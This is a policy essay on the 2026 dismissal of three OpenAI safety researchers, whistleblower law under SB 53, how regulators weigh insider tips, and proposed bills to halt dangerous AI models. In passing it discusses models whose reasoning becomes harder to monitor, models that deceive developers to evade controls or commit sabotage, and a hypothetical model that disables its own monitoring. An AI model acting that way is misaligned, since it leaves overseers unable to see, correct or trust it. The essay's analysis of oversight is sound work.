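The researchers described their jobs in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and had looked into why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested whether models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

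Korbak and Balesni worried most about losing the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Staff can read it to find out what a model is doing, as OpenAI did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies to rule these designs out. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

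On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal later described what followed in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

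### What OpenAI alleges and what the researchers deny

OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. In a 9 October statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their letter, and wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

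The researchers have given more detail, but they are also the only source for what OpenAI told each of them in private.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
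| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

Both sides seem to accept that Korbak and Balesni exchanged disappearing messages with an outsider, and that Wang had access to the inbox. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company and whether its rules at the time allowed what the researchers did. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information or its recipient. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.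 The researchers deny having been The Information's source, and so does Greenblatt. OpenAI's statement of 9 October doesn't accuse them of that leak.

The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because if the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor Korbak can use them to show whether he gave away a secret. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and an employee who fears their employer has an obvious reason to use them.

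Critics have argued that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that the three researchers report being given weak and differing reasons for dismissals that happened at the same time. That is suspicious, but a single leak inquiry could turn up different conduct by different people. If it did, OpenAI could have told each of them in writing what they had done wrong, and they say it never has. Koch (2026) stresses in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord promising to work with outside evaluators. The timing is embarrassing, but OpenAI had questioned the researchers before the accord existed.

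Wang had signed a public call to slow down AI development, but the number of colleagues who also signed favours OpenAI. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition, so her signature alone is unlikely to explain her dismissal.

### How SB 53 would apply

All three were probably covered employees. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Balesni's tests and Korbak's work on monitoring both dealt with that risk, and Wang's safety cases presumably did too. Even a court that read the definition of a covered employee narrowly would have trouble excluding them.

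SB 53 probably doesn't protect their messages to Greenblatt. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR or Redwood Research. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he wrote to Greenblatt, he would probably have no claim under SB 53, even if every message described a real danger. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. This could help Korbak show that he broke no company rule, but it doesn't make METR a protected recipient.

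The researchers have a better argument based on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak wrote on X that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, and that he believes it fired him for this. If he told a manager with authority over him, or a covered colleague with authority to fix the problem, he reported to the right person.

His report would also have to concern a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. A warning that OpenAI's monitors had missed sabotage in a particular test would fit that requirement much better than a proposal that the whole industry avoid a type of design. OpenAI could describe much of what Korbak and Balesni said as a debate about research policy. The two researchers would need to produce the actual messages, most of which OpenAI now holds.

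Next, the researchers would have to show that a protected report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in their dismissal. OpenAI could hardly claim it didn't know about their concerns, because its own statement praises their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". But it could still have fired them for something else. The best evidence would probably be how it treated the other people it questioned. The researchers' case would be much stronger if a colleague who had used Signal with outsiders but never complained about safety had kept their job, and much weaker if OpenAI had dismissed everyone who used Signal with outsiders.

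If the researchers got that far, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Citing a "breach of trust" would not be enough. A judge would want to see the policy, proof that staff knew about it and records of what each researcher did. At this stage, the loss of the Signal messages might hurt OpenAI more than the researchers, although a judge could hold the loss against the researchers if they should have kept the messages.

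None of the three appears to have sued so far.

### Reporting a danger without giving away the design

A trade secret is information that is valuable to a company because its rivals don't have it. An insider can often report a danger without revealing a trade secret. Suppose an engineer writes, "Our monitor caught 17 of 20 sabotage attempts by the old model and only 9 of 20 by the new one." This would show a regulator that the risk has grown while revealing almost nothing to competitors about how to build the new model.

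The dispute over Astra is harder because the design itself may be the danger. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed whether technical changes to the model, including "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight of its agents. An employee could not answer that question properly without describing part of the architecture, so it matters who receives the answer. SB 53 protects an employee who sends the description to California's Attorney General, who must weigh the risk to trade secrets before passing it on. If the employee instead sends it to a friend at a research group, the company loses control of it, however careful the friend is.

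Such worries about secrecy have some basis. People in this field know one another and change jobs often, and Greenblatt has since moved from Redwood to METR. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access. They disagreed about how much outsiders should see, and OpenAI apparently never set the limit clearly enough for its own contact person to know what it was.

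Anthropic's rules on sharing information are clearer. Under its agreement with METR, staff should share information with the evaluators except in certain categories, including model architectures, that Anthropic considers likely to leak. If OpenAI had given Korbak a similar list, it would be much easier to judge whether he broke the rules.

### Congress and the new evaluators

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly,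 and such a letter doesn't oblige it to.

Casar and his colleagues also cited a more useful warning, reported by the New York Times. According to the report, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is right, the company had a specific warning about its safeguards before the harm happened. The members of Congress had the story second-hand, but California's Attorney General could ask for the messages.

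OpenAI kept working with METR, although Korbak had feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop. On 16 November it signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

The terms still make it risky for an employee to confide in an assessor. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI would therefore learn who wanted to talk before Apollo had heard the concern. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

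According to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Independent confirmation is sensible to require for any claim. The weakness is that OpenAI can withhold confirmation, though Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI did so.

### The disputes of 2024

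OpenAI had earlier fired two safety staff, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (The Free Press Journal). As with Balesni's proposal, outsiders can't tell whether the document was harmless without reading the version he sent.

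Former staff said that employees who resigned had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, or they would lose millions of dollars in equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this condition in May 2024, after it became public.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted to raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation (Associated Press, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, The Star, 2024). SB 53 later gave safety staff some protection for internal warnings but none for public ones.

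A group of whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI had illegally prohibited its employees from warning regulators about the risks of its technology, according to The Maine Wire (2024). Five senators then asked the company how it treated employees who voiced concerns. A ban like this can harm a regulator more than dismissing an employee does, because the regulator never learns what employees would have reported.

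### Beri and Baker's thirty whistleblowers

These disputes all come from one company. Beri and Baker looked for wider patterns in 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the wrongdoing and what happened next.

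Many facts about motives and fears were impossible to establish, so the study reports how many cases were unclear:

| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motive | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Hope of financial gain | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Fear of losing social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |

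Motives often overlapped. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, is the only whistleblower in the sample who may have acted purely for money. But only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how well rewards work. Beri and Baker's case for rewards rests mainly on economic theory, experiments by other researchers and the record of the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme. They recommend paying AI whistleblowers at least as much as the Commission does, which is 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty.

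Only four whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. In retaliation, employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent of the sample, and 13 to 23 per cent received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

The sample contains only well-known, successful reports. Beri and Baker acknowledge that it therefore leaves out anyone who stayed silent out of fear and probably includes too few people who reported anonymously. Retaliation may have made some of the cases famous, so the true rate of retaliation could be lower. Beri assembled the dataset himself, so the judgements about motives depend heavily on one person's reading.

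The sample also differs from the people most likely to report an AI developer. The average whistleblower in it was 45, and the median organisation had about 38,000 employees. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were between 27 and 32. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, and expect this to worsen the social consequences of reporting. Close ties may also make reports less independent of one another, since two engineers who report the same danger may have heard about it from the same friend.

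### What anonymity and rewards do to the evidence

Anonymity probably brings in reports that a regulator would otherwise never see, but the regulator can't easily question the reporter. Suppose someone reports anonymously that a model disabled its own monitoring on 3 March. The regulator needs to know whether that person saw the log, heard about it from someone else or inferred it from a colleague's behaviour. It also can't tell whether five unsigned messages came from five people or from one.

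How much anonymity matters depends on what the reporter sends. An access log can be checked against the company's copy even if the sender is unknown, but an anonymous opinion about the next model is almost worthless because its value depends on who holds it and why.

Anonymity can also weaken a later claim of retaliation, since an employer can say it didn't know who made the report. Beri and Baker observe that some whistleblowers go public partly for protection, because everyone can then see if the employer punishes them.

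Rewards also bring in reports, but they give the reporter a stake in the result. Someone who invents a violation will probably get nothing, since the Commission pays only after it has imposed a penalty. A more likely problem is that an honest reporter will describe an ambiguous log as a clear breach because a breach could earn a reward. Some might also wait for a small problem to grow, which would be dangerous in an emergency. The regulator should therefore note any possible reward next to the reporter's account and give more weight to the parts that records confirm.

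SB 53 offers no reward. At the Commission's rate of 10 to 30 per cent, the maximum penalty of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. That is not much for someone who may lose a career in an industry where, according to Altman, Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An emergency order may not involve a penalty, in which case the person who prevented a disaster would get nothing under a percentage scheme. A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum once records had confirmed the main facts, whether or not the state won a case. This would also give the reporter less reason to exaggerate how bad the breach was.

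### Keeping the name from the developer

A regulator can get most of the benefits of anonymity while still being able to ask questions, if it knows who the reporter is and the developer doesn't. It has several ways to arrange this:

- **Through a lawyer or a secure website.** Beri and Baker recommend both for anonymous tips. The lawyer can pass questions to the client, and a website that allows replies lets the regulator ask "Did you see this log yourself?" before it knows the name. The reporter can reveal it later, once they trust the office.
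- **With a separate file.** Two or three officials keep the name, and the inspectors work from a summary. The summary should leave out details that only one person could know, such as the wording of a private conversation.
- **By asking for more than it needs.** If the report concerns one log from 3 March, the regulator can demand all access logs from February to April, or send the same demand to several developers.
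- **By relying on the company's records.** Once the regulator has the logs, it can base its order on them and may not need to mention the insider at all.

These methods work less well when very few people knew the secret. Another weakness is that an employer may check phones, as OpenAI did. An employee who unlocked their phone could have exposed a Signal conversation with the Attorney General as well. A regulator should tell reporters at the start which devices and apps to avoid, and keep its own copy of every message so that the reporter can safely delete theirs.

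The regulator should also give the reporter a dated receipt and keep a sealed copy of the report. If the company later dismisses the reporter, they can prove that the report came first. They would still need evidence that the company knew or suspected they had made it, which is harder to find when the regulator has kept their identity secret.

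## How courts and agencies test a report, with an example for an AI developer

A regulator that has protected the reporter's name still has to decide how much to believe the report. American courts face a similar question when police stop or search someone because of a tip. The US Supreme Court has set out what makes a tip reliable enough to justify such action, and some agencies have their own rules for screening complaints.

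### Three Supreme Court cases on tips

In May 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter claiming that a couple named Gates sold drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive their car to Florida and that the husband would fly down and drive it back full of drugs. Police and federal agents confirmed that the husband flew to Florida and set off north in the car. A judge then issued a search warrant, and police found drugs and weapons in the couple's home and car, according to Casebriefs' *Illinois v. Gates*.

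Before *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), U.S. police relying on a tip had to show both that the informant was truthful or reliable and how the informant knew. In that case, the Supreme Court replaced the two tests with a single judgement about all the circumstances, in which strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. The Court gave significant weight to details that the police had confirmed independently. By the same reasoning, a regulator could take seriously a report from an engineer with a poor reputation if she explained exactly which log she had read and where to find it.

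The Court was stricter in 2000. An anonymous caller had told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young men there, one in a plaid shirt, and saw nothing suspicious. They searched him and found a gun. In *Florida v. J.L.*, Ginsburg (2000) wrote for a unanimous Court that the search was unlawful. The caller hadn't explained how he knew about the gun or predicted anything the police could check. His description was accurate, but anyone who had seen the young man could have given it. Ginsburg wrote that a tip must be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", not just in identifying a person. Finding the gun didn't make the search lawful, because the Court judges officers by what they knew before the search.

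An AI regulator could easily make the mistake the Miami police made. Suppose an unsigned message correctly gives an unreleased model's code name and launch date, then claims the model is dangerous. The code name shows the sender has some inside knowledge, but someone in marketing might know it without having seen any test results.

Florida had asked for an exception for guns. The Justice Department argued more broadly in its brief that courts should consider how serious and immediate the threat is, and gave the example of a person carrying a bomb outside a courthouse. The Court refused the exception because anyone could then have an enemy searched by making a false phone call. But it left open whether a report of a bomb would need the same signs of reliability.

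A catastrophic AI system seems closer to the bomb than to the gun, so *J.L.* doesn't rule out acting on a poorly supported report in an extreme case. The worry about false calls still applies, though, because a rival might send a false anonymous message if that were enough to delay a launch.

Justice Anthony Kennedy added that an unidentified caller "can lie with impunity", but he also said an anonymous tip can deserve more trust, for example if the caller was right on two previous nights or risked being identified. A regulator could likewise give more weight to a report from an anonymous account whose earlier reports were accurate.

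In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld a traffic stop based on a single 911 call. A woman reported that a truck had run her off the road, and officers who stopped the truck found 30 pounds of marijuana. The Court assumed the call was anonymous and still found it sufficient, though it called this a "close case", according to the UNC School of Government's *Navarette v. California*. The call was sufficient because the caller said she had experienced the danger herself, she reported it promptly, and the emergency system could trace her call.

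Four of the nine justices disagreed, including Ginsburg (SCOTUSblog's *Navarette v. California*). Officers had followed the truck for five minutes without seeing any bad driving. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a driver drunk enough to swerve once would soon swerve again (Courthouse News). The majority replied that giving a drunk driver a second chance "could have disastrous consequences" (Case Clips, 2014).

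The same disagreement could arise over an AI model that behaves well for a week after an engineer reports it. That week is some evidence against the report, but it is weak evidence if the model misbehaves only rarely or can tell when somebody is watching.

### Why search law is only an analogy

In these cases, courts interpret the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures, to decide whether the police may look for evidence. A regulator deciding whether to halt a developer's work faces a different question, because the halt itself causes harm. A halt to training may last weeks and affect thousands of customers, while a roadside stop can be over in minutes.

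The Court's standards may also be too strict for the early steps. Many agencies can inspect a business or demand its records without suspecting anyone of a crime. The Court has allowed mine inspectors to enter without a warrant because the industry is dangerous and closely regulated. An AI regulator can use the questions from the tip cases, such as how the informant knew and which details someone else confirmed, without adopting their thresholds.

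### Two agency procedures

American intelligence employees who want to report an "urgent concern" to Congress can take it to the intelligence community's inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

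In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. He acknowledged that he hadn't witnessed most of the events. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, spent the 14 days on a preliminary review and found the complaint credible. But the acting Director didn't forward it within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The White House's record of the call later confirmed important parts of the complaint.

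Two weeks is long enough to interview the person who made the report and read some documents, but too long when the danger may arrive within days. The "appears credible" test was also meant for deciding whether to pass a complaint on, not whether to shut anything down.

US mine law connects a complaint to a shutdown more directly. A miners' representative, or a miner where there isn't one, can demand an immediate inspection if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is a violation or an imminent danger. They must sign a written notice, but the mine's operator receives a copy without their name. If the inspector then finds an imminent danger, they order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix it. The operator can challenge the order once it is issued, and it lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

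As at Theranos, the complaint only has to trigger the inspection, and the order rests on what the inspector finds. Mine law also limits the order to the dangerous part of the mine. An AI regulator could copy both features, but it would need access to the developer's models and records. Its inspectors might also need days to set up a test, whereas a mine inspector can measure methane with a handheld meter.

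### How often reports turn out to be true

In *J.L.*, Kennedy complained that Florida had given the Court no data on the reliability of anonymous tips. Official figures exist for some kinds of complaint. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported in 2017 that state inspectors had substantiated almost a third of the most serious complaints about American nursing homes between 2011 and 2015.

Employers seem to substantiate named reports more often than anonymous ones. In yearly figures from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines, they typically substantiate somewhat more than a third of anonymous reports and closer to half of named ones. These are a vendor's figures, and many of the reports concern personnel disputes, so they are a poor guide to reports about AI. An investigator who can't ask follow-up questions may also have to close a true complaint as unproven, so the gap doesn't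 show that anonymous reporters are less honest.

No comparable rate exists yet for warnings about dangerous AI models. California's first official figures on reports from AI employees aren't due until January 2027.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that in May an unreleased model broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks, and that a manager hid the result from the state. The numbers in this example are invented to show how different kinds of evidence combine. A real regulator would have to justify its own numbers.

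Before the report, the regulator thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the developer is hiding a result like this. It also thinks such a report is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 developers in this position are hiding a result. If an engineer comes forward at half of those 20, that makes 10 true reports. If an engineer makes the same claim by mistake or out of malice at one in twenty of the other 980, that makes 49 false reports. Only 10 of the 59 reports, or about 17 per cent, are then true.

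A quicker method uses odds, the chance that a claim is true compared with the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule says to multiply the old odds by how much likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true:

| Evidence so far | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| The engineer's report | 20 to 98 | 17% |
| The report, repeated by a colleague who heard it from her | 20 to 98 | 17% |
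| The report and a second, independent one | 200 to 98 | 67% |
| The report and a log twenty times likelier if the claim is true | 400 to 98 | 80% |

The colleague adds no evidence because he would repeat the claim whether or not the engineer was right. Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's board had this weakness, since so much of it came from Murati. Many real cases fall between repetition and independent confirmation. If a second engineer had seen the result but had also discussed it with the first, the regulator might multiply the odds by three, which would give 38 per cent.

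The log is stronger evidence than a second witness here because a system that automatically records test results would rarely show 14 successes that didn't happen. But the log can't prove that anyone hid the result.

A failed search is also evidence. Suppose the regulator would find the log in 80 per cent of cases where the report is true, and a misleading log in 4 per cent of cases where it is false. If the regulator searches properly and finds nothing, the chance that the report is true falls from 17 to about 4 per cent. But if the company could have deleted the log, finding nothing is much weaker evidence.

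### When is a halt worth its cost?

Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, *C* the cost of a wrongful halt, and *L* the loss from missing a real danger. If the regulator halts the work, its expected loss from being wrong is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it doesn't, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. It should act when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

and rearranging this gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose missing the danger would do 99 units of harm. A three-day hold does 1 unit of harm, so the regulator should order it if *p* is above 1/100, or 1 per cent. A 45-day halt does 25 units of harm, because customers leave and rivals catch up, so *p* must be above 25/124, or about 20 per cent. The engineer's report alone puts *p* at 17 per cent, which would justify the three-day hold but not the 45-day halt. Adding either the log or the second witness would raise *p* well above the threshold for the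 longer halt.

### What happens if the numbers are wrong

The regulator can't know the starting chance or the multipliers precisely, so it should try several:

| Assumption | After the report | After the report and the log |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 17% | 80% |
| Start at 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Start at 10% | 53% | 96% |
| Report only three times likelier if true | 6% | 55% |
| Log only five times likelier if true | 17% | 51% |

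Every version passes the 20 per cent needed for the longer halt with the log, but only the version that starts at 10 per cent passes without it. So in this example, getting the log matters more than settling the argument about the starting chance.

Past cases can also help the regulator check the numbers. A substantiation rate is the share of reported claims that proved true, so the regulator should compare it with the 17 per cent, not the 2 per cent. If a third of similar reports had turned out to be true, 17 per cent would probably be too low.

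The loss figures are harder to defend. The three-day hold requires a probability of only 1 per cent, but the regulator started at 2 per cent, so the rule, taken literally, would justify a hold on every developer before anyone had reported anything. This is because the example assumes that a three-day hold prevents the whole loss of 99 units. If the danger were spread evenly over 45 days, the hold would prevent only a fifteenth of the loss, or 6.6 units. The threshold would then rise to about 13 per cent, which the engineer's report would still meet.

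A hidden result may also never lead to serious harm. Suppose only one in ten would do so during the 45 days. The expected loss then falls to 9.9 units, and the longer halt requires a probability of 72 per cent. The log would still meet that threshold, but the second witness wouldn't. If the danger were also spread evenly over the period, even the three-day hold would require 60 per cent. A short hold therefore requires some reason to think the danger is greater during those three days, such as a planned release.

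Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If an official sets *L* at a million because the danger might be human extinction, almost any message will justify a halt. People who wanted to hurt a competitor would soon learn this. False reports would become more common, and the multiplier of ten would then be too high. This is the harassment problem from *J.L.*, and the formula doesn't solve it unless someone keeps checking how often the reports are true.

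The formula also compares a halt only with doing nothing. A regulator usually has less disruptive options, and it makes sense to try those first if there is time.

### From a preservation order to a longer halt

For the engineer's report, the steps might look like this:

1. **Preservation order.** The regulator should send this on the first day, because it costs the developer little and lets the work continue. It should cover the May test results, drafts of the summary, related messages, and a copy of the model as it was when staff tested it. A vague report that "the new model is dangerous" may not justify even this, but a report that names a test should.

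2. **Sworn interview.** The regulator asks the engineer whether she saw the result herself, who else saw it, and how she knows why it was left out. It should also ask what innocent explanation there might be. Swearing to the account gives her something to lose if she lies, which answers part of Kennedy's concern about anonymous callers. If she will answer only through a lawyer, the regulator should give the answers somewhat less weight.

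3. **Record demand.** The regulator asks the company for the records and for its own explanation. Perhaps the simulated networks were misconfigured in May, and a corrected test in June produced 4 successes out of 20. The June records would show whether the correction was genuine. A company that answers promptly with documents makes a halt less necessary, and one that stalls gives the regulator a reason to move faster.

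4. **Repeated test.** An outside evaluator runs the same 20 tasks on the preserved model, with the same settings. The evaluator shouldn't expect exactly 14 successes. A model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time will usually break into between 12 and 16 networks, so a result of 12 would support the engineer and a result of 3 would not. The evaluator should also run the tasks on models already on sale, for comparison.

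5. **Short hold.** This could stop the release, or cut the model off from the internet, for three days while the evaluator works. It makes sense if the model is about to be released or if records have gone missing. It should end automatically unless the regulator produces new evidence.

6. **Longer halt.** The regulator should normally have confirmed the result by now from records or a repeated test. It also needs evidence that serious harm could come soon and that a smaller restriction wouldn't prevent it. The order should give written reasons and say what the developer must do to have it lifted, which the June order against Claude Fable 5 didn't.

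The order of the steps can change. If the company planned to release the model tonight, the hold might have to come before the interview. The regulator would then check the report during the hold and should give the developer a quick answer.

### Anthropic's draft bill on stop orders

In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked to Politico. It would let a court stop the development, release or internal use of a dangerous model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

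Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to order a model halted. The bill would bar other federal agencies from halting a model. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

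The most useful comparison is with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue a temporary, or "provisional", order and then a final one. The details of Anthropic's draft in this table come from Wiblin, who opposes it:

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, at the Commerce Secretary's request | The Commerce Secretary |
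| What the government must show | An imminent risk, how and when the model could cause the harm, and that nothing less restrictive would work | A preliminary finding of imminent risk, then "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing |
| How a court treats the government's view | It decides from scratch | It can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful |
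| How long an order lasts | 45 days, with a full new case for renewal | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable on new findings |

Critics objected mainly to how much the government would have to prove. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI calling the bar "absurdly high". Calvin added that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer but doesn't mention considerations on the other side. In the formula, the judge would weigh *C* without being told to weigh *L*. The judge would reach that stage only after finding a risk of catastrophe, so this may be less one-sided than it sounds, but the size of the catastrophe should count too.

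Wiblin doubts whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending", the phrase the draft uses. The FRONTIER Act also uses it, but its definition is easier to satisfy than it looks. The Act requires a present or impending catastrophic *risk*, defined as one that is foreseeable and material, so the harm itself could be some way off.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers at work. The comparison is accurate for ordinary workplaces, where federal safety officials must ask a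 judge to stop an imminent danger. But the judge can grant a short order without first notifying the employer, and Congress chose a faster method for mines, where an inspector can clear the area on the spot.

Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse after the June order. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and said it might make sense to limit emergency powers if a president could use them against a company he disliked. Wiblin also considers that fear reasonable, but proposes letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a danger wouldn't go unchecked because one federal official declined to act.

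Neither bill quite fits the engineer's report. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would probably lose if it went to court with only her account and the log. It might prove that the model broke into 14 simulated networks, but not how or when the model would cause a catastrophe. That is a fair reason to refuse a 45-day halt, but not to refuse an evaluator three days to investigate.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite fault. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without notice if the danger left no time to give any, and the developer could then ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and could choose the hearing officer. No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of work without a judge looking at the evidence. "Adequate evidence" may also be a low standard,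 since in federal contracting the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened.

A better law might let the agency order a hold of a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Other features of the FRONTIER Act already suit a graded response, because an order can cover only particular users, purposes or ways of accessing a model, and it must state the conditions for lifting it.

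Both bills also affect which officials can act on an insider's warning. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It also lists state powers to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk among those to be overridden, though Wiblin notes that a drafting gap means the text wouldn't remove them. In June Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its own proposals (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued that the draft doesn't meet that standard. Cimino said Anthropic would revise this part to make clearer that states keep an important role, including in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. If the final version did remove states' power to halt a model, an engineer who warned California's Attorney General would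 depend on the Commerce Secretary to act on the warning.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The engineer's report concerns a test of an unreleased model, so both limits would exclude it.
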